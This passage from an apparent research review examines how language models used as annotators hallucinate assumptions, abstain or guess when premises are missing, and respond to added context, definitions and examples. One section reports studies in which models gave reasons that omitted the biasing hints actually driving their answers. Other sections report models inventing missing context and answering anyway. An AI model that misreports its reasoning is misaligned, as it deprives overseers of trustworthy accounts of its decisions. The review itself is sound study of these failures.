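The closest match to a hallucinated assumption comes from a study of puns. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) replaced the word that made each of 200 puns work. For example, "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" plays on "drag on", and the joke disappears if the last word becomes "wyvern" or "brag gone". Models often still labelled the altered sentences as puns. GPT-4o, the best of the seven models overall, correctly rejected only 33% of the sentences with a nonsensical sound-alike and 59% of those with a synonym for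 the hidden word, such as "prolong" for "drag on".

The prompts asked for reasons in a fixed form, with the two words the pun played on and, in one version, their meanings. Native English speakers then examined 80 wrong answers from each of three models. The most common flaw was a meaning that the context did not support, which appeared in 66 of GPT-4o's answers, 49 of Llama 3.3's and 50 of DeepSeek-R1's. Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that the models may have been "fixing" the pun, treating the text as if it contained the original word. The label would then depend on a word that isn't in the text. The sample contained only wrong answers, so it can't show how often reasons for correct labels have the same flaw.

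The fixed form helps annotation because a person can check each part separately instead of extracting premises from a paragraph. It also slightly improved the labels. Apart from one Mistral model, which did worse, F1 rose by about three percentage points on average compared with a prompt that had the same definition and examples but didn't ask for reasons.

### Whether the stated reason produced the label

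All of this would matter less if models made up their reasons after settling on a label. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the evidence that this happens. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that when a biasing feature of the prompt influenced a model's answer, the model justified the answer without mentioning that feature. In a 2025 test, reasoning models, which write out extended working before they answer, mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. In annotation, the hint might be an earlier coder's label left in the prompt or the name of a newspaper. A model could label an article *hostile* because of the newspaper it appeared in and then cite its wording as the reason.

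Other results are more reassuring. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, though models can also keep writing long after they have settled on one. Labelling a short post seldom requires much reasoning, so a model may often not need what it writes to choose a label. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than other models, but that test used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

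*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit models' explanations of their own answers, partly because a model's output varies from run to run and partly because asking for an explanation can change the answer. The premise check's repeated runs address the first problem but not the second.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a definition that makes the consequences for annotation clearer. Researchers insert something into a prompt, and a faithful explanation mentions it if and only if it changed the decision. Applied to assumptions, this gives four cases:

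| | The reason mentions the assumption | The reason omits it |
|---|---|---|
| **The label depends on it** | The premise check can find it | The premise check misses it |
| **The label doesn't depend on it** | The altered copies get the same label | There is nothing to find |

The top right cell is the serious problem. A reason that contains only supported premises is weak evidence that the label is sound, because the model may have left out an unsupported assumption that determined the label.

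An unfaithful reason can still predict errors. Ahtisham and colleagues explicitly do not assume that their models' reasons reflect how the models chose the labels. Their detector needs only a correlation between the wording of the reasons and the errors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a related benefit: a second model was better at predicting how the first would answer altered versions of a question when it was given the first model's explanation. If the only grounds a model gives for a label are missing from the text, a person should check that label, even if the model may have chosen it for other reasons.

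### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A reasoning model's working can mention a gap in the question that its final answer ignores. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that such models often identified early that a question lacked a necessary fact, then hesitated, reread the question and guessed what the user meant. Their responses were two to four times as long as their responses to complete questions. Models without reasoning training gave shorter responses and identified the problem quickly.

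*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with no definite answer. It also compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, to isolate the effect of reasoning training. After the training, the models abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, and they often invented context that the questions lacked. They expressed more uncertainty in their written reasoning than in their final answers. But counting those doubts as abstentions also flagged more questions that the models were right to answer, so searching the reasoning for doubts will produce false alarms.

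*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* measures whether models notice that information is missing separately from whether they decline to answer. An AI judge read the reasoning of two open reasoning models to see whether they had noticed. The researchers also tried a prompt telling the models to check for missing information first, and a training method that made them decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it.

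| Model | Method | Noticed the gap | Declined to answer | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| | Prompt to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| | Training to judge first | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| | Prompt to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| | Training to judge first | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

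Without the prompt, both models declined to answer in only about 40% of the cases where they had detected the gap. The prompt raised this to more than 90% but lowered accuracy on complete questions by about three percentage points. A similar instruction would be easy to add to a codebook that includes *cannot tell*. It would help less when a model doesn't detect the gap, which happened even with the prompt in 44% of cases for DeepSeek and 27% for Qwen. Models probably also don't detect the gap when familiar words, such as "the Trademarks", have a special meaning.

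Prompting a model to abstain when information is missing may not be enough for every model. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) told their models that information might be missing and that they should abstain if it was. The reasoning models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, still abstained less reliably than people, and their performance fell further behind on unanswerable questions than their counterparts' without reasoning training. They needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. The 83 people in the comparison spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

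Training seems to be part of the cause. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models only on complete problems and rewarded correct answers. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 84% to 94%, but its score for handling missing premises fell from 22.8 to 8.7. When about 30% of the training problems lacked a premise and the rewards favoured responses that dealt openly with the gap, the model scored 51.7 on missing premises and 91.5% on mathematics. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that rewarding only right answers encourages guessing.

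*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) found that training a reasoning model on one unanswerable problem made it abstain more on other unanswerable problems. In a control, restoring the single missing sentence to the training problem removed almost all of the gain, so the gain depended on the missing information rather than the topic or wording.

These experiments tested mostly small or older models on question answering, so the rates don't carry over to current commercial models. Some current models do much better when the gap is obvious, as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did on the logic problems about negation.

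Tong and colleagues also distinguish five responses to a missing premise, which are more informative than a split between answering and abstaining. A model can invent the premise silently, state its assumption, decline to answer, give an answer conditional on the missing fact, or ask for that fact. An annotation model usually has nobody to ask, but it could give a conditional answer alongside its label. For the St Brendan's post, it would write "*public* if the hospital is publicly run, *private* if not" and then choose *cannot tell*. A researcher could then look up who runs St Brendan's and fill in the label without reading the post again.

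## Whether the surrounding document helps

Information missing from a text is often elsewhere in the same document or conversation. Many projects split documents into sentences or posts and have the model label each one separately, so the model doesn't receive that information. If models make assumptions because information is missing, giving them the rest of the document or conversation (document-level context) should reduce those assumptions.

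The effect depends on what the context contains. Suppose the post about St Brendan's comes from a longer thread:

- The thread may settle the matter. The parent later mentions that St Brendan's is the private hospital on the ring road, so the right label is now *private*.
- The thread may be silent. Everyone else writes about trampolines, so the right label is still *cannot tell*.
- The thread may point the wrong way. Someone complains about the wait at a different hospital, which is public. The right label is still *cannot tell*, but the model has a new reason to choose *public*.

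The formula for adding up readings shows how context should work. A document d changes the probability of each reading a:

P(y | x, d) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) P(a | x, d)

This version assumes that the document affects the label only as evidence of which reading is right. The parking post was sincere with probability 0.55 and sarcastic with probability 0.45. Suppose its author has also written several complaints about the council, and that such complaints are nine times as likely if the post is sarcastic. The weights become 0.55 × 1 and 0.45 × 9, or 0.12 and 0.88 after rescaling. The probability of *supports* falls from 54.5% to about 16%, so *opposes* is now a safe label. If the rest of the document is equally likely under both readings, the probability should stay at 54.5% however long the document is, and a model makes an error if it treats that irrelevant text as evidence.

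### Political sentences with and without their documents

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, compared short and long inputs. Their models labelled sentences from English news articles and political manifestos with 19 values from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as "achievement", "tradition" and "security: societal". A sentence could express several values or none. Each model labelled the same 14,569 test sentences alone, with up to two sentences on either side, and with the document, which had 28 sentences on average.

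Two of the models were encoders, small models that read a text and return a probability for each label but don't generate text. Yeste and Rosso trained these, two sizes of DeBERTa, on 44,758 labelled sentences with each kind of input, so the encoders could learn which parts of the surrounding text help to predict a label. The other three were language models without this training. Their prompt gave the text and a one-line definition of each value, and they had to infer how the document bore on the sentence.

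The table shows macro-F1 on a 100-point scale. The last two columns show the effect of adding short notes about the values to the input.

| Model | Sentence | Nearby sentences | Document | Sentence and notes | Document and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 26.0 | 28.0 | 28.5 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| DeBERTa large | 24.2 | 20.7 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.8 | 19.4 | 18.1 | 21.9 | 20.2 |
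| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.5 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 24.1 | 19.4 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 20.8 | 21.6 | 20.2 | 23.6 | 22.0 |

All the scores are low, partly because many of the values are rare and about half the sentences express none. Adding the document raised the encoders' scores by 2.5 and 3.8 points but lowered Gemma's by 1.7 and Qwen's by 4.4. Mistral's score fell slightly. Scores didn't rise steadily with the amount of text, since the nearby sentences raised the smaller encoder's score but lowered the larger one's by 3.5 points.

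Many individual predictions changed in ways the averages don't show. When given the document instead of the single sentence, the smaller encoder changed the set of values it assigned to 52.8% of the sentences. Of the changed sets, 25% (about 1,900 sentences) became exactly right, 18% (about 1,400) stopped being right, and the rest were wrong both times.

One correction appears to have removed a hallucinated assumption. A sentence reported that house prices had risen by less than 1% in a year. Given only that sentence, the encoder assigned the value "achievement", apparently because the sentence mentioned rising prices. When it was also given the document and two notes on unrelated values, it correctly assigned no value.

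Yeste and Rosso suggest that the language models perform worse with the surrounding document because it adds unrelated content and makes the prompt longer. Another possible reason is that each label applies to a single sentence. An article about border security can express "security: societal" in many of its sentences but not all, and a model that has read the whole article may assign that value to a sentence that doesn't express it.

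These scores count every kind of error, not only hallucinated assumptions. A model that misapplies the definition of "humility" will mislabel sentences with or without the document. The scheme also had no *cannot tell* label. "None" meant that a sentence expressed no value, so no label covered sentences where the text left the matter open. All three language models date from 2025 or earlier, and they had no worked examples and very little room to reason. Yeste and Rosso describe the language models' scores as a lower bound, and a current commercial model might well use the document better.

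### Notes on the labels

The notes helped more reliably than the document did. Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 of them: definitions of the values, guidelines for coders and contrasts between similar values. A search program added to each input the two notes closest to it in meaning. Macro-F1 rose by 1.3 to 3.0 points for all five models at all three input lengths, although the larger encoder's gain with documents came mostly from one of its three training runs.

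To find out why, Yeste and Rosso replaced the retrieved notes with two random ones from the same collection. For Gemma, random notes added 0.8 points when it was given only the sentence and almost nothing with longer inputs, while retrieved notes added 1.3 to 2.4 points more than random ones. For the smaller encoder with documents, random notes produced 2.7 of the 3.0 points gained. The encoder was given the same 58 notes repeatedly in training and could learn the scheme from them, whichever two it received each time. Gemma couldn't learn this way and already had a short definition of every value, so it benefited mainly from notes that suited the sentence.

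The search may also have helped by providing clues to the label. Among sentences that expressed at least one value, 41% of the retrieved pairs included a note about a value the coders had chosen, compared with 19% of the random pairs.

The same hint can correct one label and cause an error in another. In one document, a minister argued that the country needed immigration to sustain its living standards. Given only that sentence, the encoder assigned "benevolence: caring". Given the document and notes about societal security, it switched to the correct label, "security: societal". In the same document, a commissioner conceded that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. The notes led the encoder to add "security: societal" to that sentence too, although the only correct label was "conformity: rules".

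### Context that bears on the question

Added text helps most when it resolves what the passage leaves unclear. Nearby messages did this for some of the cybercrime chats, and other posts by the same author can too.

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, took 491 tweets that earlier coders had labelled for the writer's stance on atheism, climate change, feminism or abortion. They added two more tweets by the same person to each, and three of the researchers relabelled the person's stance. This changed 31.7% of the labels. One tweet quoted the line "Feminism is a hate group!!" and credited it to an anti-feminist user who harasses people. The earlier coders had labelled it as against feminism, but the new label was in favour because the writer's other tweets criticised people who deny that women face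 inequality.

GPT-4o matched the new labels 69% of the time when it saw only the original tweet and 92% of the time when it saw all three. Llama 3 70B improved from 74% to 88%. Part of this gain comes from the study's design, because the researchers set the new labels using the same three tweets. A model that saw one tweet could also be marked wrong for a careful answer. One tweet in the abortion set didn't mention abortion, and the language models, like the researchers, found no stance in it. That answer counted as wrong because the writer's other tweets opposed abortion.

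The extra tweets also change the question from what a tweet expresses to what its author thinks. That suits a study of public opinion, if people's views are stable over the period, but not a study of what people post. Hate speech is more a property of the post than of the person, and the extra tweets barely helped to label it. GPT-4o labelled 50 of 76 tweets correctly with them and 48 without.

The position of the added text can matter as much as its topic. Belfathi, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple but Effective Context Retrieval for Sequential Sentence Classification*, trained encoders to label sentences in court judgments by their role, such as "issue" or "analysis". On one of their three datasets, the BERT encoder's F1 was 52.2 with no context and 67.2 when it also saw up to six preceding sentences. With random sentences from the same judgment instead, F1 fell to 46.9. Random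 sentences also lowered the score slightly on the other two datasets. The gain from preceding sentences was large because a role in that dataset lasts for between eight and nine sentences on average, so a sentence usually has the same label as the one before it, a pattern that a hospital post and its neighbours don't have.

### How context changes people's labels

People also make assumptions when they see too little context. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had crowd workers judge replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Workers rated more of the replies as relevant when they couldn't see the earlier conversation. Siro and colleagues conclude that these workers relied on assumptions about what the user had asked for and judged in the reply's favour because they had no evidence against it.

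More of the conversation made workers agree more about relevance but not about usefulness. The table shows their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judgement | No earlier conversation | Part of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Usefulness | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

When rating usefulness, workers could always see the user's next message, which often showed how the user had taken the suggestion. The full conversation gave them more to consider and more to disagree about. With only 40 replies and three workers per reply, the drop in agreement from 0.68 to 0.56 could partly be chance. For both judgements, when workers saw only the user's first request, their ratings were about as consistent as with the whole conversation, and they needed much less time. Users in these conversations usually state their preference early and keep to it, so the first request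 contains most of what a worker needs.

Context matters less often in translation. In *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments* (Kim, 2025), people rated machine translations of whole documents. Every sentence carried some information from its context, but not all of that information affected the ratings. Under the test for a hallucinated assumption, a missing fact likewise matters only if it could change the label, so the share of sentences that depend on context in some way overstates the share that a model will mislabel without it.

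Context can make people more lenient when they label abusive language, but it may not help a classifier predict their labels. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Menini and colleagues in which annotators relabelled tweets with the surrounding conversation in view. The share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. When the researchers added the relevant posts to a classifier's input, however, it did worse on the new labels.

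How much text the human coders saw affects every comparison between short and long inputs. If the coders saw a comment alone and the model sees the whole thread, the model can be right about the comment and still disagree with the gold label. A fair test needs gold labels from coders who saw the same text as the model.

### Toxicity, sarcasm and pronouns

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to label news comments for toxicity. Crowd workers had already labelled the comments, seeing each one alone. The models tended to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human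 rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

Haiku seems to treat the word "you" as a sign of hostility, even though "hard to say" was an allowed answer. Showing it the comment being answered did not correct this when Yue and Vance tested replies at different depths in a thread, although that comment shows that "you" is just the normal way to reply to someone. Deeper replies contain "you" more often, so Haiku's false alarms rise with depth. Without the earlier comment, the share of replies that Haiku called toxic rose by 1.29 percentage points more per level than the crowd's share did. With it, the difference grew to 1.59 points. Sonnet's difference hardly changed, at 1.41 points without the comment and 1.42 with it.

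The crowd's restricted view doesn't explain this result. Other raters, who could see the earlier comment, had relabelled 9,903 of the replies. They called only 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, and found slightly less toxicity in deeper replies. Haiku could also see the earlier comment, but it found more toxicity at each level. Changing "you" to "they" in both the reply and the earlier comment removed only a quarter of the difference, so Haiku was also reacting to something else in the exchange. This experiment follows one pattern of error, and the earlier comment may have improved other labels. But the experiment shows that a current model can keep the same unsupported assumption when it has the relevant context.

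In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026), trained encoders gained little from seeing the comment that a reply was answering. On English and Danish replies, the best encoder had an average F1 of 82% with that comment and 81.6% without it. One of the three labels was whether the reply agrees with the comment, which should be hard to judge without seeing it. The gain may be larger for that label than on average, or the wording of a reply may usually be enough to tell whether it agrees.

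*MuSaG* (2025), which introduces a dataset of German sarcasm, reports that adding the surrounding remarks lowered the tested models' sarcasm detection to chance, even though the prompt stated which remark to label. In one example, the speaker first comments that it all sounds done and dusted, in a tone that resembles sarcasm. Three of four models then labelled the next remark, which was sincere, as sarcastic. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble judging only the specified remark. That would be a different failure from a hallucinated assumption, but the resulting label would look the same.

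Another approach is to let the model fetch context only when it needs to. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5, now an older model, could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. With a prompt that encouraged restraint, GPT-5 opened the link to the surrounding text for 14 of the 34 items that needed it and for 11 that didn't. In another run, it opened the link for 106 items, only 28 of which needed it. Its accuracy was 94% when it didn't look at the context and 84% when it did. The items it looked up were probably harder, so the context may not have caused the drop. The more useful finding is that GPT-5 often failed to identify items that needed context, as one would expect if it treated the sentence as already clear.

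### When the document is silent

If the document doesn't contain the missing fact, the model should still answer *cannot tell*, but models often supply a value anyway, as they did for the terrorism reports.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it also works on texts without gold labels.

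Joren and colleagues tested models that are now old, and found that they declined to answer less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop was an improvement, because the documents answered many of the questions. But when the documents were insufficient, the models still often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The researchers suggest that any context may make a model more confident. Similarly, Su and Cardie's models asked fewer clarifying questions after receiving Wikipedia passages.

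The models also correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient context, mostly from what they had learned in training. That is a success in question answering, but in annotation it can lead to the Sheryl Crow problem, where a label is true but the text doesn't support it.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, got far better results from three small open models. Setiawan told the models to use only the supplied passages and to abstain if these lacked enough information, and required every response to include a decision to answer or abstain. When the passages were on a related topic but didn't contain the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the time. The required decision may have helped, because the models usually abstained even without instructions on when to abstain. An annotation project can copy this by having the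 model state whether the document contains enough information to answer the question before it chooses a label.

A separate model can also make that check. In the study by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the context was sufficient in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Declining to answer whenever the context was insufficient would have discarded many correct answers. The researchers therefore used a smaller model's sufficiency check and the answering model's confidence to identify the riskiest questions and decline them. Among the questions answered, the share answered correctly rose by up to 10%, though the sufficiency check added nothing for one model and dataset. For annotation, declining whenever the context is insufficient may be better, since a correct guess without support in the text isn't a valid label.

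When no document is available, even a likely context that a model writes for itself would only be another assumption. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026), language models wrote contexts for odd sentences, and people's average rating of how much sense the sentences made rose from 3.87 to 5.33. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" went from nonsense to almost fully sensible with either of two contexts, one in which storms could bring objects to life and another in which flashes of lightning made the figures in a painting seem to run. A model can thus make a sentence fit quite different situations, so a plausible context it has written is not evidence of what the author meant.

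### When the document points the wrong way

Setiawan also tested passages that contained a planted error. For example, one question asked who sang a certain song, and the passage named Tami Lynn. Setiawan replaced that name with "Anne Archer" and mixed the altered passage with four that didn't contain the answer. The models that had almost always abstained when the answer was missing now answered 41.6% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 74% depending on the model and question set. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

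Asking the models to reason about the evidence first lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%. A second check compared each answer with the model's answer from memory and withheld it if the two conflicted. This cut the rate to 13.3%, but it also reduced the share of questions answered when the passages were sound from 79.3% to 33.4%.

The models may not have done anything wrong. Their instructions were to answer from the passages, and without passages they answered only 12% of these questions correctly, so they usually could not have spotted the error. In annotation, a label that follows a false statement in the document is normally correct, because the task is to record what the text says. If the parent wrongly writes that St Brendan's is private, *private* is still the label the text supports.

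The result suggests that text that is true but about something else could also mislead the model. A complaint elsewhere in the thread about a long wait at a public hospital may look like enough information, as the planted name did. Yadav and colleagues found the same weakness when a vaguely named record held a figure close to the one requested. The prompt can reduce this risk by separating the passage to be labelled from its context and asking which sentence of the context settles the question. A person can then check whether that sentence is about St Brendan's.

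### Long inputs

Adding enough text to a prompt can cause errors even if the text contains nothing to distract the model. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested this by padding prompts with blank space. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, did worse as the prompts grew. Larger models were less affected. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had perfect scores on one task at every length, and Gemini did better with the longest padding on a set of school mathematics problems.

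*Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026), by contrast, found that Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen1.5 14B were still right at least 97.5% of the time with 15,000 words of irrelevant text in the prompt, though Llama took about eight times as long to respond. Irrelevant text is also easier to ignore than the rest of an article, which shares its topic and vocabulary with the passage to be labelled.

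Models seem to make up answers more often when the input is much longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Every model did worse on the longer ones, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Some questions were about things that weren't in the documents, and most models made up answers to these more often when the documents were longer. The rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4% for GLM 4.5 Air and from 41.7% to 53.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. A longer document contains more material that resembles an answer, though it should also give a model more reason to conclude that something isn't there.

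These lengths far exceed that of a news article. The documents that lowered Qwen's score by 4.4 points in the study of political values averaged 28 sentences, so distraction by related content is a likelier cause there than length. For books, court files or long threads, length is a practical concern. *Co-LMLM* (2026), which used Gemini to mark facts in documents, reports a sharp drop in annotation quality as the documents grew, but gives no figures. It switched to sending one part of a document at a time within the same conversation, so that Gemini could still refer to the earlier parts.

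Splitting a document across separate conversations brings back the original problem, because the deciding fact may be in a part the model doesn't see. Searching for relevant passages has the same weakness. In the contract tests, most searches missed the definition that mattered. A project can measure the trade-off on its gold-labelled sample by labelling each text with and without its document, then counting how many labels the document corrected and how many it made wrong. It helps to count separately for texts whose documents settle the question and texts whose documents don't, because a gain in one group can hide new assumptions in the other.

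## Whether definitions and examples in the prompt help

Besides the surrounding document, a prompt can include information about the task, such as a definition of each label or a few texts that people have already labelled. In-context learning is when a model adapts to a task from the prompt alone, without retraining.

### What each addition can supply

The table shows one prompt for the St Brendan's post in three forms. The example posts are invented.

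| Form | Contents of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | "Label the hospital in this post *public*, *private* or *cannot tell*. Post: Four hours at St Brendan's with my son's broken arm. Never again." |
| With definitions | The same, plus: "*Public*: the post states or clearly implies that the state runs the hospital. *Private*: it states or clearly implies that a company or charity does. *Cannot tell*: it does neither." |
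| Few-shot | The zero-shot prompt, plus: "'Eastfield is a state hospital and it shows': *public*. 'We paid for two nights at the Marlowe, a private clinic': *private*. 'Six hours at Kingsmead before anyone saw us': *cannot tell*." |

A definition sets the boundary of a label, for instance by stating that a charity's hospital counts as private. Examples convey the boundary less directly, but they also show the answer format and the kind of text to expect.

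Definitions and examples don't contain the missing fact, but they can make it clear that *cannot tell* is the right label without it. In the formula for adding up readings, a definition mainly affects P(y | x, a), the probability that a label is right once we know who runs the hospital. It can't change P(a | x), the probability that St Brendan's is public, because a definition of "public" contains no information about St Brendan's. Examples can change that probability, but only by showing what is common. If most example posts about long waits are labelled *public*, the model may guess *public* more often. Those guesses may often be right, but the post still doesn't support them.

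Studies use the terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot" inconsistently. Only some "few-shot" prompts include definitions, and one "zero-shot" prompt described below defines every label in a few words.

### When the model already has its own concept

The insult "you are awful at this" might count as toxic in an online game but not as hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) use this example in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* to explain why a model's own idea of "toxic" may not match the codebook's. Their full study, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), tested nine models on six toxicity datasets drawn from tweets, game chat, news comments and forums. Each dataset had its own definition of toxicity, and each model labelled 1,000 texts per dataset.

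To measure how well a model's concept fits a codebook, Casanova and colleagues asked the model to describe in its own words what content qualifies as toxic, for example. A sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, then converted both this description and the dataset's definition. The fit is the cosine similarity of the two lists, u and v:

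fit = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It equals 1 if the lists point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. The researchers averaged the result over six encoders.

Some datasets are harder than others, which could create a misleading correlation between fit and accuracy. A partial correlation controls for this by comparing models only with other models on the same dataset. It was 0.41 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.62) across 54 model-dataset pairs, so fit accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy within datasets. Models that were better at continuing a dataset's texts, a sign of having memorised them, were no more accurate.

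The measure correlates with label quality and needs no gold labels, so it is an easy first check. But the analysis didn't adjust for differences between models, and a more capable model might both write better descriptions and label better. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that a closer fit causes better labels.

### Rescue and corruption

Casanova and colleagues also asked whether a fuller prompt corrects the mistakes a model makes zero-shot. They used two rates:

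Rescue rate = zero-shot errors that the new prompt corrects / all zero-shot errors

Corruption rate = correct zero-shot labels that the new prompt makes wrong / all correct zero-shot labels

Suppose a model labels 100 posts and gets 80 right. With a definition in the prompt, it corrects 7 of its 20 errors but mislabels 5 of the 80 posts it had right. The rescue rate is 7/20, or 35%, and the corruption rate is 5/80, or about 6%. Accuracy rises only from 80% to 82%. If the model had mislabeled 7 of those 80 posts, a corruption rate of just under 9%, accuracy would have stayed at 80%.

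The real results were similar. On the five main datasets, the overall rescue rate was 34.8%, so almost two-thirds of zero-shot errors remained. But at least half of the prompts behind this figure contained a definition taken from a different dataset, so it doesn't measure how well a good prompt corrects errors.

The table shows average accuracy for each type of prompt. The last column comes from a smaller test on two other tasks, detecting irony and telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

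| Added to the task name | Toxicity | Irony and subjectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.3% | 65.1% |
| The dataset's own definition | 82.0% | 68.5% |
| Four examples | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| Own definition and four examples | 81.6% | not tested |
| Another dataset's definition | 80.0% | not tested |

The published figures allow an estimate of the rescue rate for the dataset's own definition, because with only two labels, every change was either a correction or a new error. The definition changed 11.3% of labels and raised accuracy by 1.7 points, so it must have corrected about 6.5 labels in every 100 and introduced errors in about 4.8. This gives a rescue rate of about 33% and a corruption rate of about 6%. For a broad definition of gaming toxicity, which belonged to none of the five datasets, the same calculation gives about 24% and 11%. Correct definitions therefore did better than this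 wrong one, but they still left most errors in place.

Examples helped much more with irony and subjectivity, where four examples corrected 45% of the errors. The models had more to learn on these tasks, since their zero-shot accuracy was only 65%.

A high rescue rate, the share of a model's errors that a prompt corrects, doesn't always mean the prompt helped. Given a definition of hate speech from a Twitter dataset, Mistral Small corrected 73.7% of its errors but also changed 21% of its correct labels to wrong ones. Any prompt that makes a model change many of its labels will correct some errors.

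Confident errors were the hardest to correct. Prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors a model had made with 60–70% confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with more than 90%. The rate also fell at the lowest confidence levels. Many of those texts were fragments of game chat, such as "noob" or "bot", whose toxicity depends on a conversation the model couldn't see. This is consistent with the idea that definitions and examples can't replace missing context.

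Repeated correction in one conversation worked even less well. Casanova and colleagues gave six of the models a sample of their own errors, along with their earlier answers and confidence. Adding examples corrected 7.5% of the errors, adding the definition brought the total to 16.3%, and asking the model to reconsider brought it to 18.7%. For errors made with more than 90% confidence, the final total was 8.5%. The models may have done worse because the conversation included their previous answers, which they tended to repeat. If so, labeling a text again in a new conversation is better than asking the model to correct its first label.

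### Confidently applying the wrong definition

Definitions from other datasets changed the models' labels. Narrow definitions, which require an attack on a protected group, lowered the share of texts the models labeled toxic to between 7 and 12 percentage points below the true share. The two broadest definitions raised it to between 9 and 13 points above the true share. Average confidence hardly changed, at 87% with no definition and between 85% and 91% with a wrong one. That is reasonable if the number measures confidence that the label fits the definition given, but researchers can't use it to tell whether the definition is wrong.

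When the Fox News dataset's definition was wrongly used for the other four datasets, accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 82.0% for the correct definitions. The comparison is unfair because the 82.6% leaves out the Fox News comments, which are among the hardest texts in the study. On those other four datasets, the six models with published figures averaged about 81.5% with no definition.

Casanova and colleagues also conclude that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model, because the definition changed accuracy by 17 points and the model by about 5. But the 17-point figure comes only from the Fox News comments, and on the other four datasets accuracy varied by 6 to 8 points depending on which wrong definition the models used. The wording of a definition is still worth testing, but the gap between the two effects is smaller than the comparison of 17 with 5 suggests.

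All nine models, which include Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, are old, and the newest dates from 2025. Current models follow instructions better in many settings. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did so when the prompt redefined a mathematical symbol. The rescue rates could therefore be higher today, but nobody has repeated the full study with current models.

### Whether models follow a codebook

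Academic codebooks are more demanding than a short definition of toxicity. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) assembled three from political science, covering protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and the policies in party manifestos. They point out that projects define even a familiar word like "protest" differently. One codebook counts rallies in support of a person or policy as protests and another explicitly excludes them, so a model that relies on a general definition of protest can't satisfy both.

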